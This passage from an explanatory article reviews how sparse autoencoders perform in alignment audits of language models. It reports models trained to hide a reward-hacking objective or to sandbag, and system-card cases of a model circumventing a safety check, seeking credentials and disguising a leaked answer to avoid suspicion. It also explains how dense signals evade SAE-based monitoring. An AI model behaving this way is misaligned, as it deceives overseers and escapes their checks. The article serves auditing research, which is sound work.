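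An auditor who reads only the list of active latents could then know less than before. In Deng and colleagues' design, information that an ordinary SAE would show as dense latents, such as position in a paragraph, may move to 24 unlabeled numbers. The auditor can't simply label each number, because it need not mean anything on its own. Any invertible mixture of the 24 numbers, with a matching change to $U$, gives exactly the same path.

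On the other hand, the auditor knows to look in the dense path, and its 24 dimensions are easier to study than a signal spread over hundreds of latents. An experimenter can also remove or change the whole path at once. But knowing where to look helps only if the path is narrow. A skip transcoder's matrix can use every dimension of the MLP's input, so knowing that a signal passes through it barely narrows the search.

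The risk of missing a dense signal is greatest when the linear part also carries information from layer to layer. Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into one for the residual stream. Everything already in the stream then bypasses the latents, which describe only part of what the MLP adds. If an early layer writes a dense signal that stays unchanged for the next 20 layers, the latents in those layers don't have to respond to it, even though it is present on every token and later layers can still use it.

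## How sparse autoencoders have performed in alignment audits

An auditor who uses an SAE usually starts from its list of active latents. Researchers have tested how well this works by planting hidden behaviour in models and asking auditors to find it. The results range from one very quick success to almost no benefit.

### The steps of an audit

The details vary, but an audit with an SAE usually goes like this:

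1. The auditor chooses prompts that might bring out the hidden behaviour, such as questions about the model's goals or examples of its odd replies.
2. The auditor runs the model on these prompts and records each latent's value at each token.
3. A prompt can activate a great many latents, so the auditor ranks them by their value at one token or by their total over all tokens. The auditor may also discard latents that respond only to grammar or formatting.
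4. The auditor reads the labels of the top latents. A label is a short description, written by a person or a language model, of the text that activates a latent most strongly.
5. The auditor forms a hypothesis about what the model is doing.
6. The auditor tests it by questioning the model, searching its training data, or steering with the latent to see whether the behaviour changes.

The SAE operates in the second step. The other steps depend on the auditor's choices, and an auditor who picks the wrong prompt or token can miss a relevant latent.

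### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers train chatbots to write replies that it scores highly. If the reward model has flaws, a chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of being helpful.

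Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as fake blog posts and paper abstracts, that described the flaws as real discoveries. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them, using example replies followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. The model also began to exploit the other five flaws and new ones described in its prompt, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly like. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

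Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample, or 0.01%, were synthetic documents. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to the flaws and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | SAEs allowed | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
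|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data | No | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | Not found after more than 70 |

All three teams with data succeeded by finding the synthetic documents. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents active at the full stop. The researcher went through almost 200 latents before reaching one that was most active on the synthetic documents. Inspecting the latents active at "behaviors" instead would have led to it much sooner.

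Team 2 began by listing the model's odd habits. It found a latent that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Latents with similar directions led the team to a few training examples that contained text from a hidden scratchpad. The team then wrote the start of a reply in the style of that scratchpad and let the model continue. This technique, known as prefilling, exposed more odd habits. When the team put all the habits into one prompt, the eighth most active latent was about flaws in reward models.

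Team 3 used prefilling without SAEs. The model's continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found one of the documents by searching for the names of two invented people.

Team 1's time probably overstates how much SAEs helped. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but split it in two after one member found the documents before most of the others had woken up. The 1.5 hours is therefore the time taken by the fastest person in a larger group. The rest of that group needed about three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs.

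### What the SAEs added

Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 could have succeeded with a simple search. They used a small, separate model to rank the training documents by similarity in meaning to Team 1's prompt, and a synthetic document came 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal anything hidden inside that model. Team 1's latent may have just responded to the topic of AI misbehaviour, which the prompt and the synthetic documents share.

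SAEs had a clearer advantage when the prompt and the documents had little in common. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the training data for similar text finds other recipes, but the latents active on the recipe include some for flaws in reward models. In another example, the model added gold's atomic number to an answer about wedding rings, because one of the invented flaws favoured such details. A latent for flaws in reward models ranked 18th out of a million by total activity on that reply, and 51st on a poem that ended with a rhyme about itself. An auditor reading down the list could plausibly have reached it in both cases. However, these ranks come from an SAE that Marks and colleagues trained after the game, and it had better latents for the flaws than the SAEs the teams used.

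Marks and colleagues also examined the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, where they suspected the model stores information about the assistant's character. In 100 ordinary chats, 83 latents were active on more than 90% of these markers. Two of the 83, active on 96% and 91% of the markers, were for flaws in reward models. Both are dense on this marker, though not necessarily across all tokens. An auditor who discarded every latent active in nearly all chats would have lost them. Marks and colleagues thought of examining the marker only after noticing that one of these two latents was often active there, so a blinded auditor might not have tried it.

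To check whether latents for flaws in reward models cause the model's habits, researchers steered with each latent and measured the effect on a habit, such as adding chocolate. The latents for these flaws ranked highly when the steering was strong and the ranking ignored the direction of the effect. The direction was often puzzling. For some habits, strengthening one of these latents made the habit less likely, and the researchers could not explain why.

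Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that they would need more blinded experiments to know whether it helps in practice. Their model may have been unusually easy to audit because its training data explained the reason for its behaviour. Auditors interpret latents by reading the training text that activates them, so the latents would have been harder to interpret without text explaining the objective.

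### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an automated investigator instead, so it could compare tools over thousands of runs.

The benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate replies that give nothing away, or KTO, which also trains it away from replies that confess. These combinations give four models for each behaviour.

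The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target and, in most experiments, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

The SAE tool follows the steps described earlier, except that the investigator can't choose the prompts. It runs the target on 50 fixed prompts and records the activations at layer 50. It then converts the activations into latents, using an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on the original Llama model, and keeps the 50 latents with the highest values at each token. A separate copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards latents whose labels describe syntax or other low-level details.

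Finally, the same model scores how well the remaining labels at each token fit together, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4. For example, the tool would probably keep a token labeled "AI governance", "regulation" and "criticism of government" but drop one labeled "weather", "contract law" and "football". Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cutoff by testing different values on 12 of the models. Lower values let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

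With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has another language model write up to 100 pieces of text, which the target continues as plain text rather than as a chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Sheshadri and colleagues first reported about 37% for chat alone, but later found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

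How a model was trained made a large difference. The table shows the average effect of the five white-box tools (including SAEs), which use the target's internal activations, compared with chat alone.

| Behaviour taught with | Trained not to confess with | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
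| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

These averages include a tool that steered the target towards honesty, which greatly reduced the investigator's success rate, to 22.3% overall. The better white-box tools therefore had higher success rates than the averages in the table.

The success of the best black-box tool, which uses only the target's text, also depended on the training method. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents. But on models trained with example conversations and KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, so the failure of SAEs on these models is weak evidence of a problem specific to SAEs.

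SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool, because latents for AI governance and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. This model was one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, so it may be a favourable case.

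### From evidence to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated the tools without the investigator. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output and guessed the behaviour directly. In another, a language model given the right answer judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but hardly helped the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

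Part of the problem is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the listed test cases. The SAE tool found a closely related latent, labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The connection is easy to see for someone who already knows about the cheating, but to an investigator who doesn't, the label could equally mean that the model is good at programming or tends to bring it up in unrelated conversations.

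Black-box evidence can fail in the same way. One model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for a tendency to flatter the user.

A tool can also distract the investigator from methods that work. After reading summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often. In half of these runs, the investigator used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. A different problem was that steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have.

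In other cases, the investigator barely used the tool. It never tried the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Having another model write the prompts solved much of this problem, which helps explain why the best tools worked this way. The SAE tool always uses the same 50 prompts, so it doesn't need this help, but the investigator still has to pick out the relevant labels from a long list. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may need less help turning access to a model into useful evidence.

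### Models that hide their abilities

A model is sandbagging if it conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which they had trained to underperform as a stand-in for sandbagging. One, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tasks unless its prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The remaining three had not been trained to underperform, but two of them had odd habits that might make auditors suspicious, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

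The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They classified two correctly in a second phase, when they could also train the models. They did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, which both derive from that model. On the tests, latents for programming errors, hedging and refusal were more common among the most active ones in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, whose top latents more often concerned the task itself, for example step-by-step reasoning. Taylor and colleagues consider this weak evidence that a model is knowingly making mistakes or holding back.

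Taylor and colleagues also examined a latent labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". Its activity rose more from ordinary chats to the tests in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But it was not among the most active latents, so an auditor reading the top of the list would not have seen it. It was also unusually weak in Cedar's ordinary chats, and the difference on the tests appeared only after they corrected for this. Even then, its activity only weakly tracked how much Cedar was underperforming. The auditors could not have made these comparisons because they had neither the original model nor the password.

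On the tests, the original Llama's most active latent was for explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. This latent was not among the top 20 in ordinary chats. An auditor could easily have taken it as a sign of sandbagging, even though the original model wasn't sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues knew which models were underperforming when they did this analysis, and they did not apply SAEs to the three innocent models in the game. We therefore can't estimate from their results how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. False accusations could be common even if each suspicious label is rare. If an auditor reads 20 labels for each model, and each label independently has a 5% chance of looking like a sign of sandbagging, 64% of innocent models will have at least one suspicious label. Taylor and colleagues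 disagreed about how useful SAEs would have been during the game.

### SAEs in system cards

Anthropic has also used SAEs to study its new models before release, when nobody yet knows what there is to find. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with" SAEs and other interpretability methods as practical tools. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using them to monitor training on a larger scale than before.

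For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The company selected latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. If a latent's highest value in a transcript was in the 99th percentile of a reference set, the system flagged the transcript. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with an innocent explanation, such as stories in which a character lies, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

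A cutoff like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each latent. With 100 independent latents, it would flag about 63% of ordinary transcripts, so the method relies heavily on the filtering that follows. The system can still draw attention to episodes that people might otherwise overlook. In one episode, a bug in the training task left the model without a tool to delete files it was supposed to delete. It emptied the files instead, and a latent for guilt and shame was active while it considered this plan.

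Anthropic is cautious about interpreting such latents. In another case, a safety check stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script, and the model planned a way around the check. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active, though the text mentioned neither. But a second method, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model treated its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents reflected the attempt to get around the check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

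You also can't tell from a latent's label how it affects behaviour. In one case, a latent for unsafe and risky code was active while the model tried to extract missing credentials from another program's memory. When Anthropic weakened this latent, the model looked for ordinary ways to do the task. Strengthening it also made the model search less for credentials, this time because it refused to continue more often. In some other cases, strengthening a latent moderately made the bad behaviour more likely, while strengthening it further made the behaviour less likely. Anthropic suggests that a latent like this represents both the action and its wrongness.

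These case studies come from early versions of Mythos Preview, and some of the behaviour was obvious without an SAE. In one case, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure but widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the time. But the model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have caught this from the text alone.

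No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an accident. This inference relies on the SAE more than the others do. An active latent is at least some evidence about what the model represents, but the absence of worrying latents is evidence of an accident only if the SAE would probably have shown them during a deliberate search.

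## Whether dense signals explain what audits miss

Dense signals might explain some of the weak results from SAE-based audits, because a model could use a dense signal on every token without it affecting the labels an auditor reads. But none of the audits in the previous section traced a failure to a dense signal, and more ordinary explanations fit the results at least as well.

### Where an audit could lose a dense signal

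An SAE may omit a weak dense signal entirely from its reconstruction. Even if the signal is strong enough to have latents, the auditor can still miss them later.

The most direct way for an audit to miss dense signals is to discard every latent active on more than, say, 10% of tokens. Auditors may be tempted to do this because many dense latents have no known meaning. Adding a linear path, as Deng and colleagues did, would have a similar effect. However, Sheshadri and colleagues describe no density filter in their SAE tool, so a filter can't explain its poor results.

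Labels can also mislead, because they are based only on the tokens where a latent is most active. Suppose a signal's values follow a bell curve and its label is based on the top 20 of a million tokens. Those 20 tokens are all more than 4.1 standard deviations above the average. The label may describe what makes those tokens extreme, not what the signal tracks on the other 99.998%.

Next, the auditor ranks the latents. Sheshadri and colleagues' tool keeps the 50 highest values at each token, so it can omit a latent that always has a modest value when latents for the current topic have higher ones. Ranking by the total over a whole chat favours dense latents. In a 500-token chat, a latent with a value of 1 on every token totals 500, while one with a value of 20 on five tokens totals 100. But harmless dense latents, such as those for position, also have high totals on every prompt, so the auditor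 may subtract each latent's usual value. This also removes any hidden signal that is always present if the usual value comes from other chats with the same model, but not if it comes from the model before fine-tuning.

Ranking latents by ablation has a similar weakness. Researchers often replace a latent's value with its average, which changes nothing if the value is constant. The latent then seems unimportant even if the model relies on it heavily.

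Finally, Sheshadri and colleagues' tool filters the labels. A language model removes low-level latents, with instructions to exclude a latent "when in doubt" and to drop generic AI behaviours and latents without a meaningful description. This filter would probably remove a dense latent with a vague label, but would keep one with a clear label about goals. The coherence filter, which drops tokens whose labels don't fit together, should do less harm, because a dense latent is active at nearly every token and the auditor will see it if even one of those tokens passes.

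### A vector added to every token

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to the activation of every token at the layer the auditor studies, so that $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}$. An SAE for the new model can keep all the latents of the original SAE and change only the biases:

$$\mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{c}.$$

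The encoder's scores are then

$$W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{c} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}},$$

exactly as before. Every latent keeps its old value, the decoder bias supplies $\mathbf{c}$, and the reconstruction error stays the same. If the original SAE was the best possible for its model, this one is the best possible for the new model. No latent marks the change, however strongly it affects behaviour.

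The auditor could instead use the original model's SAE. The shift then changes each latent's score by the dot product of $\mathbf{c}$ and the latent's encoder weights. Suppose $\mathbf{c}$ has length 2 and each latent's encoder weights equal its unit-length decoder direction. The table shows what happens under JumpReLU on tokens where the affected latents scored 0 before the shift.

| Latents that overlap with the shift | Threshold | Result |
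|---|---|---|
| One that points along it | 1 | It switches on with a value of 2 |
| 16 perpendicular ones, each with a cosine similarity of 0.25 | 0.4 | All 16 switch on with a value of 0.5 |
| The same 16 | 1 | All stay off, and the whole shift goes into the error |

The single latent is a clear lead because it used to be rare and is now active everywhere. The 16 latents with small values are a poor lead, since their labels may describe 16 unrelated topics. If the threshold is 1, the shift changes the list only where one of these latents was already close to switching on, as when a score rises from 0.7 to 1.2. A few irrelevant topics then appear slightly more often.

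*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the original model's SAE to find the latents that fine-tuning disrupts. Because the SAE stays fixed, any change in the latents must come from a change in the activations. However, the activations can also change without affecting any latent.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) tests another option, which is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. In our example this difference is always $\mathbf{c}$, so the decoder bias can reconstruct it without any latents. An auditor who reads only the latents will therefore miss the shift, even though it is easy to see in the bias.

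Real fine-tuning can come close to this example. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They trained only a small add-on to one layer and examined the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line. Their lengths and signs could still differ between tokens, and a decoder bias would absorb only their average.

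*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found a constant bias in many other narrowly fine-tuned models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the bias much weaker, and broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The example is therefore more realistic for the specially trained models that researchers use to test audits than for an ordinary chatbot.

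### Behaviour that needs a trigger

Now suppose the behaviour and the internal change behind it appear only after a password. The change is rare, so an SAE can give it a latent that adds little to the sparsity penalty, as long as the SAE's training text contains the password often enough. The auditor's main problem is finding the password, because the latent stays off without it. A constant shift is present on any prompt, even a greeting, but the SAE may have no latent for it.

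One of Sheshadri and colleagues' hidden behaviours has a trigger of this kind. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this. The SAE tool's fixed prompts include questions such as "What are you not allowed to say?", which are unlikely to elicit the behaviour. A tool that made the model write the user's messages succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The white-box tools probably failed here more because of the prompts than because of density.

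However, behaviour that depends on a trigger can have a constant cause, so an auditor can't assume that a rare behaviour comes from a rare internal signal. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector and added it at the last token before the model's answer, whether or not the prompt contained a trigger. The model then chose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe option otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change what the last token attends to, because the trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's attention queries from the layer where they added the vector onwards.

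### Latents for a misaligned persona

The best evidence that SAEs can find safety-relevant changes comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it malicious on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance.

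They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the original base model, and looked for the latents responsible in three steps:

1. They averaged each latent's value over 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents that rose most.
2. They steered GPT-4o with each of these to see which ones made it misaligned, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent.
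3. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects and read the text that activated them.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Among the advice and code models compared, the increase in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the tests at that level still detected no misalignment.

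Many of the ten latents respond to a property of a long passage, such as sarcasm, rather than to particular words. Such passages are uncommon in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on it can learn latents for them. Fine-tuning may then make the same latent active on many more tokens. A signal can therefore be dense in the audited model and still have a clear latent, as long as it was rare in the SAE's training text. This is the case in the first row of the table above, where an existing latent points along the shift.

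Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models before and after a short, narrow round of training. But when they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so an auditor could plausibly have found them by reading that list.

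### Scoring latents by their effect on a reply

The latents that change most are not always the ones that cause the behaviour, and there may be no earlier model to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore proposed a score that uses a single model. For a latent with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a prompt token $t$, it is

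$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on a reply, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. A latent scores highly if moving along its direction would make the reply more likely and the activation lies further in that direction than average. They averaged the score over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the score for a well-behaved reply to the same prompt.

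They tested this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information and on one that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the 100 highest-scoring latents included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity differed most between the model and an aligned one. The same latent came first in both cases, one for provocative and extreme language. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%.

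The score has an advantage for weak dense signals. It uses the activation's component along a latent's direction, not the latent's own value, so a signal can count even where the latent is off. But if $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ comes from the fine-tuned model itself, a constant shift cancels:

$$(\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{c}) - (\bar{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}.$$

The shift then contributes nothing to the second factor, even if it causes all the misbehaviour. Using the original model's average would avoid this, but the auditor would again need two models.

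### Training against the latents

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether suppressing such latents during training prevents emergent misalignment. They chose 20 latents in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and added a fine-tuning penalty for moving them in the direction associated with misalignment. Without the penalty, models fine-tuned to give bad financial advice gave misaligned replies to general questions 40% of the time. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of replies were then incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and raised incoherence by less than three percentage points. Penalising random latents worked less well.

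These 20 latents therefore seem to cover most of what the model first uses to become misaligned. But with longer training, misalignment returned despite the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the trained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's at each token it generated, the misalignment disappeared. So the signal must still have been passing through that layer, along directions the 20 latents did not cover.

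This could be a dense signal that the SAE leaves in its reconstruction error. But a second search of the same layer found new latents that could steer the behaviour, and penalising them as well kept misalignment lower. The same dictionary therefore captured at least part of the new route, and the main problem may have been that penalising 20 latents was not enough.

A small analysis posted online in 2026 looked for signs of concealment in an open copy of the model with a hidden objective. It compared 3,573 pairs of replies, each with one reply that hid the objective and one that confessed it, and found 43 latents that were significantly more active when the model hid it. This is weak evidence that SAEs can detect concealment. The two replies contain different words, and the activations of some of these latents also differed between them in the original Llama, which has no hidden objective.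 The analysis covered one layer and did not test whether the latents affect behaviour. It also averaged each reply's activations before applying the SAE. Averaging preserves a signal that is constant across tokens but divides one that appears on 1% of tokens by 100, so the method was better suited to detecting dense signals than a normal audit is.

### Other reasons for weak audit results

If density were the main problem, tools without a sparsity limit should do much better than SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into predicted tokens, has no sparsity limit, but it helped as little as SAEs did. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, did better. They exposed the model that was sceptical of AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, more often than SAEs did. But they read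 layer 40, while the SAE and the logit lens read layer 50, so the choice of layer could account for some of the difference.

The training data used by Sheshadri and colleagues also counts against density as the main explanation. Half of their example conversations were ordinary chats, whereas their synthetic documents all described the hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text weakens the constant shift, so the models trained on documents should have the stronger shifts. Yet these models were easier to audit. This is only indirect evidence, because the documents also state the behaviour in words, which helps an auditor in other ways.

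Poor labels probably cause some failures. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats automatic labels as hypotheses to test, because they can be too broad or describe a superficial cue. Latents can also depend on more context than a label conveys. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) covers only latents that were active often enough to study and still activated on at least 90% of their own examples after those were shortened. In Gemma Scope SAEs with a million latents, these two conditions excluded 79% of the latents.

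The SAE may also have no suitable latent for a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE trained on the original Llama, before the model learned any of the hidden behaviours. Retraining the SAE doesn't necessarily help if the change to the model is small. Crosscoders resemble SAEs but learn one dictionary for two models. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

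Even a latent with the right direction may not respond when it should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 features had a closely matching latent that was never active when the feature was present. This can happen when the model stores a feature in the opposite direction to another, and the latent points towards the other feature. Steering with such a latent still works, but its activity can't be used to detect the original feature. In a published SAE for GPT-2, Bal found close matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the 7 failed in this way.

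Finally, an investigator can have the right latent and not use it, as happened with the model that cheated on programming problems, and a better dictionary would not have helped there. The sandbagging game is even weaker evidence about dense signals, because Taylor and colleagues' auditors did not use SAEs.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they planted a behaviour in a dense part of a model's activations and then audited the model with an SAE. Such an experiment should be feasible, because Wang, Engels and colleagues have shown that a fixed vector can produce complex behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their automated investigator.

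The researchers could train vectors that produce one behaviour, such as flattery, in four versions of a model. They would add the vector on every token in two versions, and only at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in the other two, so that the signal is rare. Within each pair, one vector would point along a clearly labelled latent, and the other would be perpendicular to every latent related to the behaviour. All four versions should flatter users equally often. A vector added at one token may need to be larger to have the same effect, so the researchers would also have to check whether size alone explains the results.

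The investigator would audit these models and some unmodified ones, with and without the SAE, and the researchers would record the step at which each signal disappeared. They could then compare the explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The SAE helps less when the vector is on every token | Density |
| The SAE helps only when the vector has a labelled latent | Missing latents |
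| The SAE rarely helps, even with a rare signal and a labelled latent | Filters, or how the investigator uses the tool |

The experiment would need about 170 runs for each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 35% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. With 16 runs per model, as in *AuditBench*, that means 11 models for each condition, and more if some behaviours are much easier to find than others.

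## Linear probes and activation differences

A dense signal that an SAE leaves out of its reconstruction is still present in the activation. Researchers can recover the signal if they know its direction, by projecting each activation onto that direction, and this works whether or not the signal is rare. To find the direction, they need labelled examples or two sets of activations to compare.

### Three ways to find a direction

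A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The most common kind uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an activation $\mathbf{x}$ has some property as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is high for examples labelled as having the property and low for the rest.

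A difference-of-means vector needs no such training. The researcher averages the activations of two groups, such as honest and dishonest replies, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_A - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_B.$$

The score of a new activation is its component along $\mathbf{d}$.

The average activation difference compares two models on the same text. If $\mathbf{h}_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$, then over $N$ texts it is

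$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

This requires the model from before fine-tuning but no labels. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every token's activation, $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j$ equals that vector.

Density is no obstacle to a linear probe. Suppose a model carries a signal $s$ along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ perpendicular to everything else. The signal averages 0.2 when the model lies and −0.2 when it is honest, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. If lies and honest replies are equally common, the variance of $s$ is 0.05, as in the last row of the earlier JumpReLU table. The SAE's two latents switch on only when $s$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which now happens on about 0.1% of tokens. On the rest, both are off whether the model is lying or not. A probe that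 uses the sign of $s$ to tell lies from honest replies is right on 98% of tokens.

A weak signal can still be hard to find with few examples. The difference of means is $0.4\mathbf{v}$ plus random error from other directions. If there are 2,000 other directions, each with a variance of 0.01, and each group has 100 examples, the error has a length of about 0.63, which is more than the signal's 0.4. With 10,000 examples per group, the error's length falls to about 0.06.

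### Probes compared with sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that tried to train dense latents away, also tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

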